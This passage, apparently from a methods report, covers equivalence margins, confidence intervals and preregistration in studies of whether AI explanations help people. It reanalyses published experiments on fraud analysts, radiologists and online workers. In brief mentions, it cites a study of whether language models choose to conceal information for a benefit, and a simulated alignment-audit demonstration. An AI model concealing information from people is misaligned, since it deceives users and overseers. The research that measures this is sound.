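Another approach is to find the smallest change that people notice. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes a study in which people filled in a mood questionnaire twice and said whether their mood had changed. The scores of those who reported "a little" change had shifted by 0.26 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale, which suggests a minimum of about 0.3. This approach makes sense for outcomes that people can feel, such as trust or mental effort, but not for errors caught, because no reviewer can sense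 that they now miss 28 serious errors in a hundred instead of 30.

For replications, researchers can base the margin on the sample size of the earlier study. Simonsohn's "small telescopes" approach, which the chapter also explains, sets the margin at the effect size that the earlier study had a 33% chance of detecting. If the replication rules out an effect that large, the earlier study was too small to have reliably detected the true effect. For an earlier study with 50 people per group, the margin is 0.31 standard deviations, or 3.9 points in the worked example. A replication with 2.5 times as many people has about 80% power to rule out an effect of that size if the true effect is zero.

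This margin depends only on how many people the first team recruited. It would be 0.72 standard deviations (9 points) with 10 people per group and about 0.1 with 500. The method can therefore show that an earlier study was weak evidence for its claim, but not that the explanation is useless. Some researchers instead set the margin to the smallest effect that their own sample can detect. That rewards small studies, because recruiting fewer people widens the margin.

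Conventional values are the easiest thresholds to apply. Many researchers call a standardised difference of 0.2 "small" and treat anything below it as negligible. But these values are also the hardest to defend. *Benchmarks*, a chapter in an online guide to effect sizes, advises against using them as the smallest effect of interest because they carry no information about practical relevance. The same standardised value also corresponds to a smaller gain in accuracy when each person judges more outputs. Haag's pooled benefit is well below 0.2, but if a gain of that size (about 1.1 points) applied to catching errors, it would pay for itself once a missed error cost more than about $1,800.

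A conventional threshold is still useful for comparing studies with different purposes, as in a meta-analysis. For a decision about one tool, a threshold based on a rough cost estimate is better, or on expert judgement where costs are unknown.

### How much could an explanation add?

A margin of five points is informative only if the task leaves room for a gain of five points. Guo and colleagues propose estimating that room before testing an explanation on people. Their method assigns a score to every combination of decision and true answer, then calculates how well an ideal reasoner, who knows how the information relates to the truth, would do with different information. The framework compares the behavioural value of explanations, which is their measured effect on people's scores, with two other quantities:

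- The **theoretic value** is the ideal reasoner's score when it sees the features of each case, minus its score when it knows only how common each answer is. It depends on the task and not on any particular explanation.
- The **human-complementary value** is the ideal reasoner's score when it sees the features, minus its score when it sees only the decisions that people made without explanations. It measures how much useful information people have left unused.

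Suppose reviewers in the AI-only condition already judge 93% of outputs correctly, and even an ideal reasoner could reach only 96% because the remaining outputs are ambiguous. Explanations can then add at most three points. With enough participants, a study with a margin of ±5 points would find equivalence whether the explanations were excellent or useless, provided they did not do much harm. Because the task leaves so little room for improvement, this result could not be used to judge the explanation method. If the break-even gain is five points, the team can skip the study, because no explanation can reach that gain on this task.

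Guo and colleagues applied the framework to two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether book or beer reviews were positive or negative.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | Highlighted words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
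| Deceptive reviews | Similar examples | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Deceptive reviews | Randomly highlighted words | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Four types | 0 to +1 | all within −1 to +2 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Four types | −2 to 0 | all within −3 to +1 |

People were poor at spotting deception without help. Their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, so explanations could add a lot. On the sentiment task, most explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions did not already reflect. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone applying the framework in advance would have predicted that explanations would not help with sentiment.

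That prediction is less certain than it seems, because it relies on the information in the explanation itself. An explanation can also help by directing attention to useful parts of the text, and the paper attributes most of the potential benefit for deceptive reviews to this route. A low value for the explanation alone therefore does not rule out a benefit. The gap between the ideal reasoner's score and people's current score is a firmer limit on the benefit.

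In the deception result, accuracy rose by 7 points even with random highlights, which served as placebo explanations. The interval overlaps heavily with the one for real highlights, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the content of the explanation, such as closer reading.

The ideal score is an estimate. Nearly every review is unique, so nobody can observe how often a given text turns out to be deceptive. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar texts and calculate the ideal score for the groups. A person who reads the full text may have more information than the grouped data contain and could in principle beat this score. They note that the limit is guaranteed only if participants see the grouped information as well. An estimated ceiling of one point is still a good reason to choose a harder task, but an estimated ceiling close to the margin is weak evidence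 about whether the task allows a benefit that large.

The framework can also show when people's use of explanations, rather than the explanations themselves, limits performance. In a demonstration modelled on an alignment audit, the language model Qwen3-14B stood in for a human auditor and judged whether another model's training data had included toxic comments. It received descriptions of one to five features of that model's internal activity. Its accuracy did not improve with one feature and rose by 4 points with five, whereas the ideal reasoner gained almost nothing after the third. The simulated auditor did not use all the information it had, so better training might help it more than better explanations. Whether human auditors would do the same is unknown.

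If a team cannot agree on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm, it can repeat the calculation for every possible weighting of the two and take the lowest value. If that value exceeds the smallest effect of interest, the task has enough room for an effect of that size under any weighting.

### Margins in recent studies

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) show good practice in setting a margin. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, they asked 1,919 job seekers to choose between hypothetical AI hiring systems. They tested whether safeguards such as a right of appeal became more valuable to applicants as the share of qualified people wrongly rejected rose from 10% to 30%. They preregistered an equivalence margin of ±0.05 for the change in the probability of choosing a system. They called this margin a substantive judgement and showed how the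 conclusions changed at ±0.03 and ±0.07. Appeals passed the equivalence test at ±0.03, while human involvement in the decision passed only at ±0.07.

The margin's one weakness is that it is the same for every safeguard. A right of appeal raised the probability of choosing a system by 0.156, so a change of 0.05 would be about a third of its value. An independent bias audit raised it by only 0.068, so the same change would be nearly three-quarters of its value. The 90% interval for the audit includes an increase of up to 0.032, almost half the audit's average value. The conclusion that a safeguard's value holds steady is therefore much stronger for appeals than for audits.

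*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) measures how often reviewers of AI-written code mention existing code outside the proposed change. In the study plan, Farrag set 1% as the share below which such mentions would be too rare to matter for review practice. The observed share was 6.5%. Readers can easily dispute this threshold because it is in natural units and comes with a reason. But Farrag set the plan's thresholds after seeing estimates from an earlier round. In another comparison, the difference between AI-written and human-written code fell just inside the equivalence margin. Farrag sensibly treats that evidence as unsettled, since a slightly narrower margin would have reversed the conclusion.

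An equivalence margin is harder to interpret when no reason is given for it. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) used a margin of ±10 percentage points of success in an experiment with 40 tasks, and acknowledges that its archived materials contain no justification based on deployment costs or power. One estimated loss was exactly 10 points, equal to the margin, so the equivalence test gave p = 0.500. Without a reason for the margin, readers could not tell whether a user should accept even a precisely measured loss of 5 points.

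*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) shows the problem with choosing the margin late. The researchers preregistered a plan to set the sample size from pilot results, but the pilot effects were close to zero, and detecting effects that small would have taken an unrealistic number of people. They later chose a margin of ±5 tokens, which was 5% of what each player received in the cooperation game, or about 0.24 standard deviations. The data ruled out effects of more than about 4 tokens. If the researchers had chosen the margin first, they could have used it instead of the pilot effects to plan the sample size.

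An equivalence test can tell us very little if its margin is wide and chosen after the fact. In *Outer Limits*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 219 people rate whether Reddit posts seemed altered. After finding no significant differences, they ran exploratory equivalence tests with bounds of d = ±0.5, and every comparison passed. With about 110 people on each side of the main comparisons, a difference has to reach about 0.27 standard deviations to be significant, and anything below about 0.28 passes the equivalence test, so almost any non-significant result would have counted as equivalent. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they had not specified the bounds in advance. Bounds this wide would be useless for evaluating explanations, because the true effect probably lies inside them in nearly every setting.

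*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests what language models can report about their own computation. Instead of choosing an equivalence margin, it reports the tightest one that its more than 11,000 paired trials support. As the paper argues, this means the researchers don't have to choose a margin, but readers then have to choose their own. A margin reported this way rules out large effects, but it establishes equivalence only for readers whose own margin is at least as wide.

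*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* warns that its exclusion bounds do not limit the total that smaller effects could reach over repeated rounds. A margin that suits a single decision may therefore be too wide for a tool that people use at every step of a long process.

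## What do studies reporting a benefit, or none, establish?

Readers can apply a margin to a published experiment even if its authors never chose one. They need the estimated benefit and its 95% confidence interval. Papers often omit the interval but give enough information to calculate it:

- If the paper gives a standard error, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or slightly more in a small sample.
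- If it gives only an exact p-value, dividing the size of the estimate by the matching z-value yields the standard error. For p = 0.079, for example, z is 1.76.
- If it gives averages, standard deviations (SD) and group sizes, the standard error of the difference is √(SD₁²/n₁ + SD₂²/n₂). For a share of correct decisions, SD² is the share multiplied by one minus the share.

No single margin suits every task, but using the five points of accuracy from the worked example makes results easier to compare. A study shows a benefit if its 95% interval lies above zero, and rules out a useful benefit if the upper end of its 90% interval is below five points. A study that does neither is inconclusive.

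### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the clearest evidence of a benefit. In two preregistered experiments, experts inspected images with the help of an AI score. One group saw only the score, and the other also saw a heatmap of the image regions that influenced it.

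At a Siemens factory, 48 workers each checked 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards rejected and the share of faultless boards approved, was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with heatmaps. The estimated benefit was 7.65 percentage points with a standard error of 2.18, giving an interval of 7.65 ± 2.01 × 2.18, or 3.3 to 12.0 points. In the other experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 4.69 points with a standard error of 1.80, giving an interval of 1.1 to 8.3 points.

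Both experiments therefore show a benefit, but neither shows that the benefit exceeds five points. If the groups were equal in size, the SMDs were about 1.0 and 0.5, far above Haag's average of 0.09. Finding a small fault in a picture may be one of the tasks where explanations help much more than usual. Neither experiment had a placebo heatmap, so part of the benefit could come from people looking more closely rather than from what the heatmap showed.

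The radiologists did not find more lesions with the heatmaps. Both groups found 90.4% of them, a difference of −0.01 points (standard error 2.24). The 95% interval runs from −4.5 to +4.4, and the upper limit of the 90% interval is +3.7, which rules out a five-point benefit. All of the gain in balanced accuracy came from the healthy X-rays, where accuracy must have risen by about 9.4 points, or four fewer false alarms in 43 images. Fewer false alarms spare patients unnecessary scans, but a hospital that wanted to miss fewer lesions would have little reason to add the heatmaps.

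Even that limit applies mainly to the seven lesion X-rays that the radiologists viewed. If the effect of heatmaps varied across such images with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would be √(2.24² + 10²/7), or about 4.4 points, and the 90% interval would run from about −7 to +7.

Senoner and colleagues attribute the benefits to experts following the AI more often when it was right and overruling it more often when it was wrong. Factory workers with heatmaps overruled more of the wrong predictions than those without (96.9% against 86.4%), but radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer (50.8% against 57.7%). The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five images in each experiment, so neither comparison is strong evidence about whether heatmaps help people catch an AI's errors.

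The paper also repeats the observed-power argument by calling the factory experiment well-powered because the effect was large. The experiment's standard error was 2.18 points, so the design had 80% power to detect a benefit of 6.1 points (2.8 × 2.18), regardless of the result.

### When only one type of explanation is significant

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, showed 236 online workers an AI's prediction and asked them to estimate house prices. One group saw no explanation, and a second saw how much each feature influenced the prediction. The third saw point counterfactuals, each a single set of changes to the house that would lower the prediction by 50,000. The fourth saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature. Each person was in only one group, although the abstract calls the design "within-subjects".

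The paper gives estimates and p-values for the error in people's price estimates, from which the intervals follow:

| Explanation | Change in error against no explanation | p-value | Calculated 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | below 0.05 | −0.30 to −0.03 |
| Point counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 | −0.26 to +0.01 |
| Feature importance | −0.097 | 0.163 | −0.23 to +0.04 |

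For point counterfactuals, the standard error is 0.123 / 1.76, or 0.070. The first row uses the same value because the paper gives no exact p-value for that result. The units are standard deviations of transformed errors, so readers cannot tell how much money the improvement represents.

According to the abstract, the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations" over the other types. But the paper also reports no significant differences between types of explanation. The gap between interval and point counterfactuals is only 0.041, with a confidence interval from about −0.10 to +0.18, so either could be better. The benefit of interval counterfactuals is also fragile, because its p-value with the borrowed standard error is about 0.02, just above the 0.017 threshold set by a simple correction for three comparisons.

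Röber and colleagues also write that they could not support earlier findings that point counterfactuals help. Their result does not contradict those findings either. The estimate for point counterfactuals is three-quarters as large as the one for interval counterfactuals, and the data exclude only reductions in error of more than 0.26.

The claim of better "model understanding" is also based on these price estimates, which people made while seeing the AI's prediction. A later part of the experiment tested understanding more directly by asking people to predict the AI's output. The groups did not differ significantly on this task, and the main text gives no estimates for that comparison.

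In the final part, people with interval counterfactuals chose more often to let the AI decide. The coefficient of 3.989 means their odds of doing so were 54 times as high as without explanations. If the p-value was just under 0.01, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 1,100 times, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is very uncertain.

### "No significant effect" on accuracy or overreliance

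In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues recruited 300 online workers, who each made 50 predictions about either people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. For each task, 50 people worked without AI, 50 saw an AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a rule that explained it. The last two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy on either task (p = 0.28 for incomes, above 0.75 for reoffending).

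The text does not give the group averages for the income task, but readers can approximate the difference between them. The overall standard deviation of accuracy was 10.9 points, and differences between groups accounted for about 21% of the variance. The standard deviation within groups was therefore about 10.9 × √0.79, or 9.7 points, which gives the difference a standard error of 9.7 × √(2/50), or 1.9 points. The p-value of 0.28 includes a correction for multiple comparisons. The uncorrected p-value implies a difference of about 1.5 standard errors if the correction covered three groups and 2.1 if it covered all six.

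Explanations raised accuracy on the income task by about 3 or 4 points, depending on the calculation. The direction follows from the p-values for the comparisons with the group that had no AI. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to +7 points for the lower estimate and from just above 0 to +8 for the higher one. By either calculation, the experiment did not rule out a useful benefit.

The abstract's phrase "no conclusive evidence" fits these data. In the discussion, Alufaisan and colleagues go further and state that the lack of a significant, practically relevant effect was not due to low power. They had planned for 80% power to detect a "medium" effect in the design as a whole, but after the correction, the comparison between the two AI groups had only about 40% to 60% power to detect a five-point benefit.

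A paper that reports a non-significant effect without an estimate gives readers even less information. In the experiment reported in *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people judged whether 15 students were likely to graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave wrong advice about four of the students. About half of the participants saw the advice immediately (the one-step workflow), while the others had to make an initial decision before seeing it (the two-step workflow). In each workflow, about half also saw explanations.

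The two-step workflow increased overreliance, the rate at which people accepted wrong advice. The coefficient was 0.46 (p = 0.001), which implies a standard error of 0.14 (0.46 / 3.29). The odds of accepting wrong advice were 1.6 times as high with the two-step workflow, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.1. The abstract reports "no evidence" that the workflow reduces overreliance, which understates the result, since the interval excludes any reduction. But all participants saw the same four errors, so the effect could differ for other errors.

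Spillner and colleagues report only that explanations had no significant effect on overreliance. The groups were nearly equal in size, so the standard error was probably also about 0.14. Even if the estimate was zero, explanations could change the odds of accepting wrong advice by anything from a 24% decrease to a 31% increase. If people without explanations accepted half of the wrong advice, people with explanations could accept between 43% and 57% of it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether explanations help people resist bad advice.

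The paper reports self-rated trust in enough detail to calculate intervals. On a five-point scale, explanations changed average trust by −0.16 in the one-step workflow (interval −0.37 to +0.05) and by +0.14 in the two-step workflow (−0.05 to +0.33). Both intervals include zero, so these averages do not establish Spillner and colleagues' conclusion that explanations lowered trust in the first workflow and raised it in the second. The difference between the two changes is 0.30 (interval 0.01 to 0.59), which suggests that the effect depends on the workflow.

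### Comparing better and worse explanations

Some experiments give every participant an explanation and vary its quality. They can show how much quality matters, but not whether people would do better with no explanation.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, randomly assigned 200 people to four groups. They learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves, using heatmaps meant to mark the part of the curve that determined the answer. The highlighted region overlapped the correct one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice trials, the groups correctly predicted 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of 20 new answers, respectively, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

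The researchers preregistered the study and paired every significance test with a non-inferiority test. Their margin was 10 percentage points, or two more errors in 20 trials.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | The paper's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% correct | −6.6 | −14.8 to +1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Meaningful reduction |
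| 55% against 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to +3.2 | No meaningful difference |

"Inconclusive" is the right label for the first row. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 points, but the standard deviation was 23.7 in the group with fully correct heatmaps, where some people learned the rule and others kept guessing. The extra spread raised the smallest reduction the first comparison could reliably detect from 8.6 points to about 10.

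"Meaningful reduction" is a misleading label, because it means only that the reduction was significant and that the data did not rule out a reduction of 10 points or more. To show that a reduction exceeds 10 points, the researchers would need a minimum-effect test, whose p-value is one minus that of the non-inferiority test. The minimum-effect p-value is 0.044 for the comparison of 55% with 100%, 0.114 for 70% with 100%, and 0.73 for 70% with 85%. Only the reduction from 100% to 55% is therefore significantly larger than 10 points.

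The final row is weak evidence for a different reason. The group with 70% correct heatmaps was already within five points of chance. A further drop of 10 points would have put people well below chance, which could happen only if the heatmaps misled them. Baer and colleagues interpret the pattern as a threshold below which further errors in the explanation stop mattering. But accuracy fell by similar amounts in the first two steps (6.6 and 8.1 points), so it may have declined steadily until it was close to chance.

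Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice flaws in a model's chain-of-thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Each of 800 online workers saw one moral scenario with an image, a model's verdict and its reasoning. The workers reported errors in 15.5% of sound explanations, 39.4% of those with a missing step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail.

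The figure of 39.4% overstates how many people noticed a missing step, because some would have reported an error anyway. It is 23.9 points higher than the rate for sound explanations. Dividing the width of each published interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of 3.6 and 2.6 points, which combine to 4.4, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from 15 to 33 points. The question about errors also came first, and people might notice fewer errors in ordinary use, where nothing prompts them to look.

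Park and colleagues also conclude that a confident tone reduces error detection while leaving trust largely unchanged. People reported errors in 40.5% of confidently worded explanations and 47.0% of neutral ones. The interval for the raw difference runs from −15 to +2 points, but a model that accounts for differences between scenarios finds a significant effect. The rates average 46% across the three tones and 58% across the three types of flaw, so the tone figures must include sound explanations. A confident tone may therefore make people less willing to report errors in both sound and flawed explanations, without making them worse at telling the two apart.

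The paper infers from a non-significant test that tone did not change trust, but the data do support this conclusion. Average trust was 2.70 out of 7 with both tones, and the interval for the difference is about ±0.25. The paper also describes trust as "largely unchanged" when a step was missing, but its own model shows a significant drop of 0.37 points.

### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

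Two experiments tested explanations on the same three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real online purchases that an AI had scored for risk. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared the score alone with three standard explanation methods (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter), each of which listed the six features that had most influenced the score. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work.

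| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, as in the real data |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Purchases per condition | 200 with the score alone, 300 per explanation method | 500 |
| Accuracy with the score alone | 51.0% | 82.2% |
| Average accuracy with explanations | 58.3% | 82.0% |
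| Benefit of explanations (95% interval) | +7.3 points (−0.4 to +14.9) | −0.2 points (−4.1 to +3.7) |

The intervals were calculated for this report. For example, the standard error for Jesus and colleagues is √(0.510 × 0.490 / 200 + 0.583 × 0.417 / 900), or 3.9 percentage points. This treats the decisions as independent, which is optimistic because only three people made them.

The abstract of *How can I choose an explainer?* reports that all three methods "improve accuracy" over the score alone. According to the results section, the improvement was not significant, even at the 10% level the researchers used. They had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of 15 points. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the paper as having found a significant increase, which appears to overstate its result.

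The estimated benefits differ by 7.5 points, with an interval from about −1 to +16, so chance could explain the difference. The evidence that the set-up matters is stronger for the AI score. Compared with no AI, showing the score lowered accuracy by 11.0 points in the earlier experiment and raised it by 5.6 in the later one, a difference of 16.6 points with an interval from 6 to 27. The cause could be the share of fraud, the option to escalate or the analysts' greater experience, because all of these changed between the experiments.

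At the realistic fraud rate, accuracy is also a poor measure of the analysts' work, because someone who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used "percent dollar regret", the value lost to wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would earn. A missed fraud costs three times the value of the purchase, and a wrongly declined sale costs 0.8 times its value. LIME had the highest accuracy of any condition (83.2%) but also the highest regret (11.6%, against 8.9% with the score alone). The paper shows intervals for regret only as bars in a chart, so readers can't easily calculate which differences the data rule out.

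The more worrying result is that the analysts caught 49.3% of frauds with the score alone but an average of 39.2% with explanations. There were only about 75 frauds in each condition, so the interval for the difference runs from −23 to +3 points. The paper correctly reports no significant difference, but the data are compatible with a serious harm. The extra missed frauds barely affected overall accuracy because a realistically small share of the purchases were fraudulent. If half had been fraudulent, and the analysts had missed frauds and flagged legitimate purchases at the same rates, explanations would have lowered accuracy by three to five points.

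Explanations also slowed the analysts down, by 15.9 seconds per purchase with SHAP (p = 0.02) and 14.2 with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). These figures give intervals of about 2 to 29 and 1 to 27 seconds, respectively. However, the analysts saw the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first type of explanation, so some of the delay may reflect unfamiliarity. In the study's 2022 preprint, the researchers add that some analysts seem to have checked the explanations against the data more thoroughly than they would at work.

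*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023), a later article by two of the fraud study's authors, draws a much broader conclusion: "Existing XAI methods are not useful for decision-making". It cites the fraud study and one on matching papers to peer reviewers as support. The fraud study tested three similar methods on three people, and it excludes even a five-point gain in accuracy only for those three. If the benefit varied between analysts with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error for analysts in general would be √(2.0² + 5²/3), or 3.5 points, and the interval would be at least as wide as −7 to +7. This matters less to the company, because all of its available analysts took part.

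### Precision and realism

The table sorts the comparisons between explanations and AI-only support. It omits the experiments by Baer and Park and their colleagues, which had no group without explanations.

| Result | Participants | Benefit (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, defects | 48 factory workers, familiar products | +7.7 points (3.3 to 12.0) | Benefit shown |
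| Senoner and colleagues, X-rays | 113 radiologists, real images | +4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3) | Benefit shown |
| Röber and colleagues, interval counterfactuals | Online workers, synthetic housing data | 0.16 SD (0.03 to 0.30) | Benefit shown, weakly |
| Senoner and colleagues, lesions found | 113 radiologists, seven images with lesions | 0.0 points (−4.5 to +4.4) | Useful benefit ruled out for these images |
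| Amarasinghe and colleagues, accuracy | 3 fraud analysts, realistic cases | −0.2 points (−4.1 to +3.7) | Useful benefit ruled out for these analysts |
| Jesus and colleagues, accuracy | 3 fraud analysts, half of cases fraudulent | +7.3 points (−0.4 to +14.9) | Inconclusive |
| Alufaisan and colleagues, incomes | 100 online workers, real data | +3 or +4 points (about −1 to +8) | Inconclusive |
| Röber and colleagues, point counterfactuals | Online workers, synthetic housing data | 0.12 SD (−0.01 to 0.26) | Inconclusive |
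| Spillner and colleagues, overreliance | 298 online workers, simulated AI | Not reported | Inconclusive |

An interval describes uncertainty only about the effect in the experiment's own task, and a larger sample does not make that task more like the real one. Suppose Jesus and colleagues had used 50 times as many purchases and found the same seven-point gain. The interval would have been about ±1 point, but half of the purchases would still have been fraudulent, and a missed fraud would still have counted the same as a declined sale. A company that relied on this result might have bought explanations that saved it no money.

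The share of faulty cases also affects how useful the factory heatmaps would be. They raised the share of defective boards that workers rejected by 11.0 points (interval 3.6 to 18.4). That is about 15 more defects caught per 1,000 boards at the experiment's defect rate of 14%, but it would be only about one at a rate of 1%. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that defects and lesions were more common than in ordinary work, but argue that this hardly matters because both groups saw the same images. This makes the groups comparable, but it does not show that the benefit would be the same when faults are rare and people expect to find none.

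Realistic studies also have drawbacks. Experts are scarce, and the 56 workers who started the factory experiment were everyone available on one shift. The events that matter most are also rare in realistic cases, which is why 500 purchases gave such an imprecise estimate of the frauds caught. Including more faulty cases makes that estimate more precise but may change how people behave. Researchers can also answer some questions only with artificial tasks. Baer and colleagues could set the correctness of an explanation to exactly 85% only because they had invented the rule behind the answers, whereas with a real model nobody would have known the correct explanation.

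## What do preregistration and registered reports add?

A p-value or confidence interval is valid only if the researchers would have run the same analysis whatever the data had looked like. Readers can rarely check this from a finished paper. The researchers may have measured five outcomes and reported one, or chosen their equivalence margin after seeing the interval. With *preregistration*, researchers publish a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, sample size and analysis before they see the data, so readers can detect such choices. For a *registered report*, a journal also has the plan peer reviewed and agrees in principle, before data collection, to publish the article whatever the result.

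### How undisclosed choices create false positives

Suppose explanations have no effect, and the team in the worked example measures accuracy, speed, trust, reliance and self-rated understanding. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Outcomes from the same people usually correlate, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the chance is still about 18%.

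Subgroups and flexible stopping raise the chance further. The figures below assume independent outcomes and equal numbers of novices and experts.

| What the team tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| One outcome, once | 5% |
| One outcome, on everybody, on novices only and on experts only | 11% |
| Five outcomes, once each | 23% |
| Five outcomes, and again with twice as many people if none is significant | 35% |
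| Five outcomes, each on everybody, on novices only and on experts only | 46% |

Researchers can also choose which data to exclude. *Heterogeneity estimates in a biased world* simulates researchers who run their analysis with and without outliers, defined as scores at least two standard deviations from the mean. *Big little lies* describes 12 p-hacking strategies and warns that no list could be complete.

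Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-positive psychology*, used simulations to show how these choices together increase false positives. When four practices were combined, about 60% of the simulated studies gave a significant result even though there was no effect, according to a later commentary, *False False Positive Psychology* (2021). That figure applies to researchers who use all four practices, and it does not estimate how many published findings are false.

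Researchers can do all of this in good faith. After seeing the results, a team may decide that experts were the more relevant group, or that one questionnaire worked better than another. But if the novices' result had been the significant one, the team would probably have found an equally good reason to prefer novices.

Studies that use AI agents as participants leave even more room for choice, because researchers can change the model, prompt and settings within seconds. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number influence a later estimate. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and exclusion rule, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a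 robust finding.

### How the same choices create a false "no effect"

A developer who wants to show that a tool does no harm benefits from non-significant results, and flexible choices produce these even more easily. Suppose explanations lower accuracy by five points. With 50 people per group, a single test has about a 51% chance of detecting the harm. If the developer has two equally good measures with independent errors, the chance that at least one shows no significant harm is 74%. With five measures, it is 97%.

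An equivalence test offers no protection if the team chooses the margin after seeing the results. In the worked example, the 90% interval runs from −2.2 to +6.2 points, which fails a margin of ±5 but passes one of ±7. A team that has seen this interval can declare seven points negligible, and readers can't tell that it would otherwise have chosen five.

When the equivalence margin is set in standard deviations, a noisier outcome can make equivalence easier to find, because noise shrinks the standardised benefit. Suppose each person judges 80 outputs and a five-point benefit lies outside a margin of ±0.4 standard deviations. A team with enough participants could still find "equivalence" by analysing only each person's first ten judgements, even though the explanations help just as much.

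### What a preregistration has to fix

To close off these options, a preregistration has to be specific enough that two analysts who followed it would reach the same result. For the worked example, it could read as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI system | Exact model version, with a saved copy of every output and explanation that participants will see |
| Primary outcome | Share of 20 outputs that a person judges correctly; all other outcomes are secondary |
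| Comparison group | AI-only condition, with random assignment |
| Equivalence margin | ±5 points, with the reason for choosing it |
| Sample size | 180 people per group, with no analysis before the last person finishes |
| Exclusions | People who fail an attention check before random assignment, and nobody afterwards |
| Statistical model | One score per person, and the difference between group averages with 90% and 95% intervals |

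With 180 people per group, the study has 97% power to detect a five-point benefit. It also has 90% power to show equivalence if the true benefit of explanations is 0.09 standard deviations, the average in Haag's meta-analysis.

The last item is the conclusion that each possible result would justify:

- If the 90% interval lies entirely above +5 points, explanations have a useful benefit.
- If it lies entirely within ±5 points, explanations make no useful difference, even if the benefit is significantly above zero.
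- If it lies entirely below −5 points, explanations do serious harm.
- In every other case, the study does not settle whether the effect is large enough to matter.

Without such rules, researchers can still choose what a result means after seeing it. Senoner and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that heatmaps improve performance, "measured by the balanced accuracy and defect detection rate", without specifying which measure would decide whether it passed. In their experiment with radiologists, balanced accuracy improved but the share of lesions found did not. They reported both results, but readers cannot tell from the preregistration whether the hypothesis passed.

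A good sample-size statement takes one sentence. The registrations for *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on whether personalised AI scenarios make distant policy risks feel closer, gave a target of 300 people per group and specified 80% power to detect an SMD of 0.23 in a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. Readers can check this with the formula for the minimum detectable effect, which gives 2.8 × √(2/300) ≈ 0.23.

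Researchers can also preregister the conditions under which a result should not count. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, studied whether language models prefer to conceal information when doing so brings a benefit. Shkolnikov set an equivalence margin of ±0.05 in advance and checked whether the models had recognized the benefit described in the prompt. Some checks failed, so Shkolnikov reported the affected comparisons as exploratory. In a user study, the equivalent would be a question that tests whether participants read the explanations.

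For studies with AI agents, Vaccaro's template adds the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, the number of retries, and how many prompts and models the researchers tried during piloting. Testing fifteen prompts before registering one is acceptable, but readers should know about it, because the chosen prompt may have given the expected result by chance.

### What a reader can check in a registry

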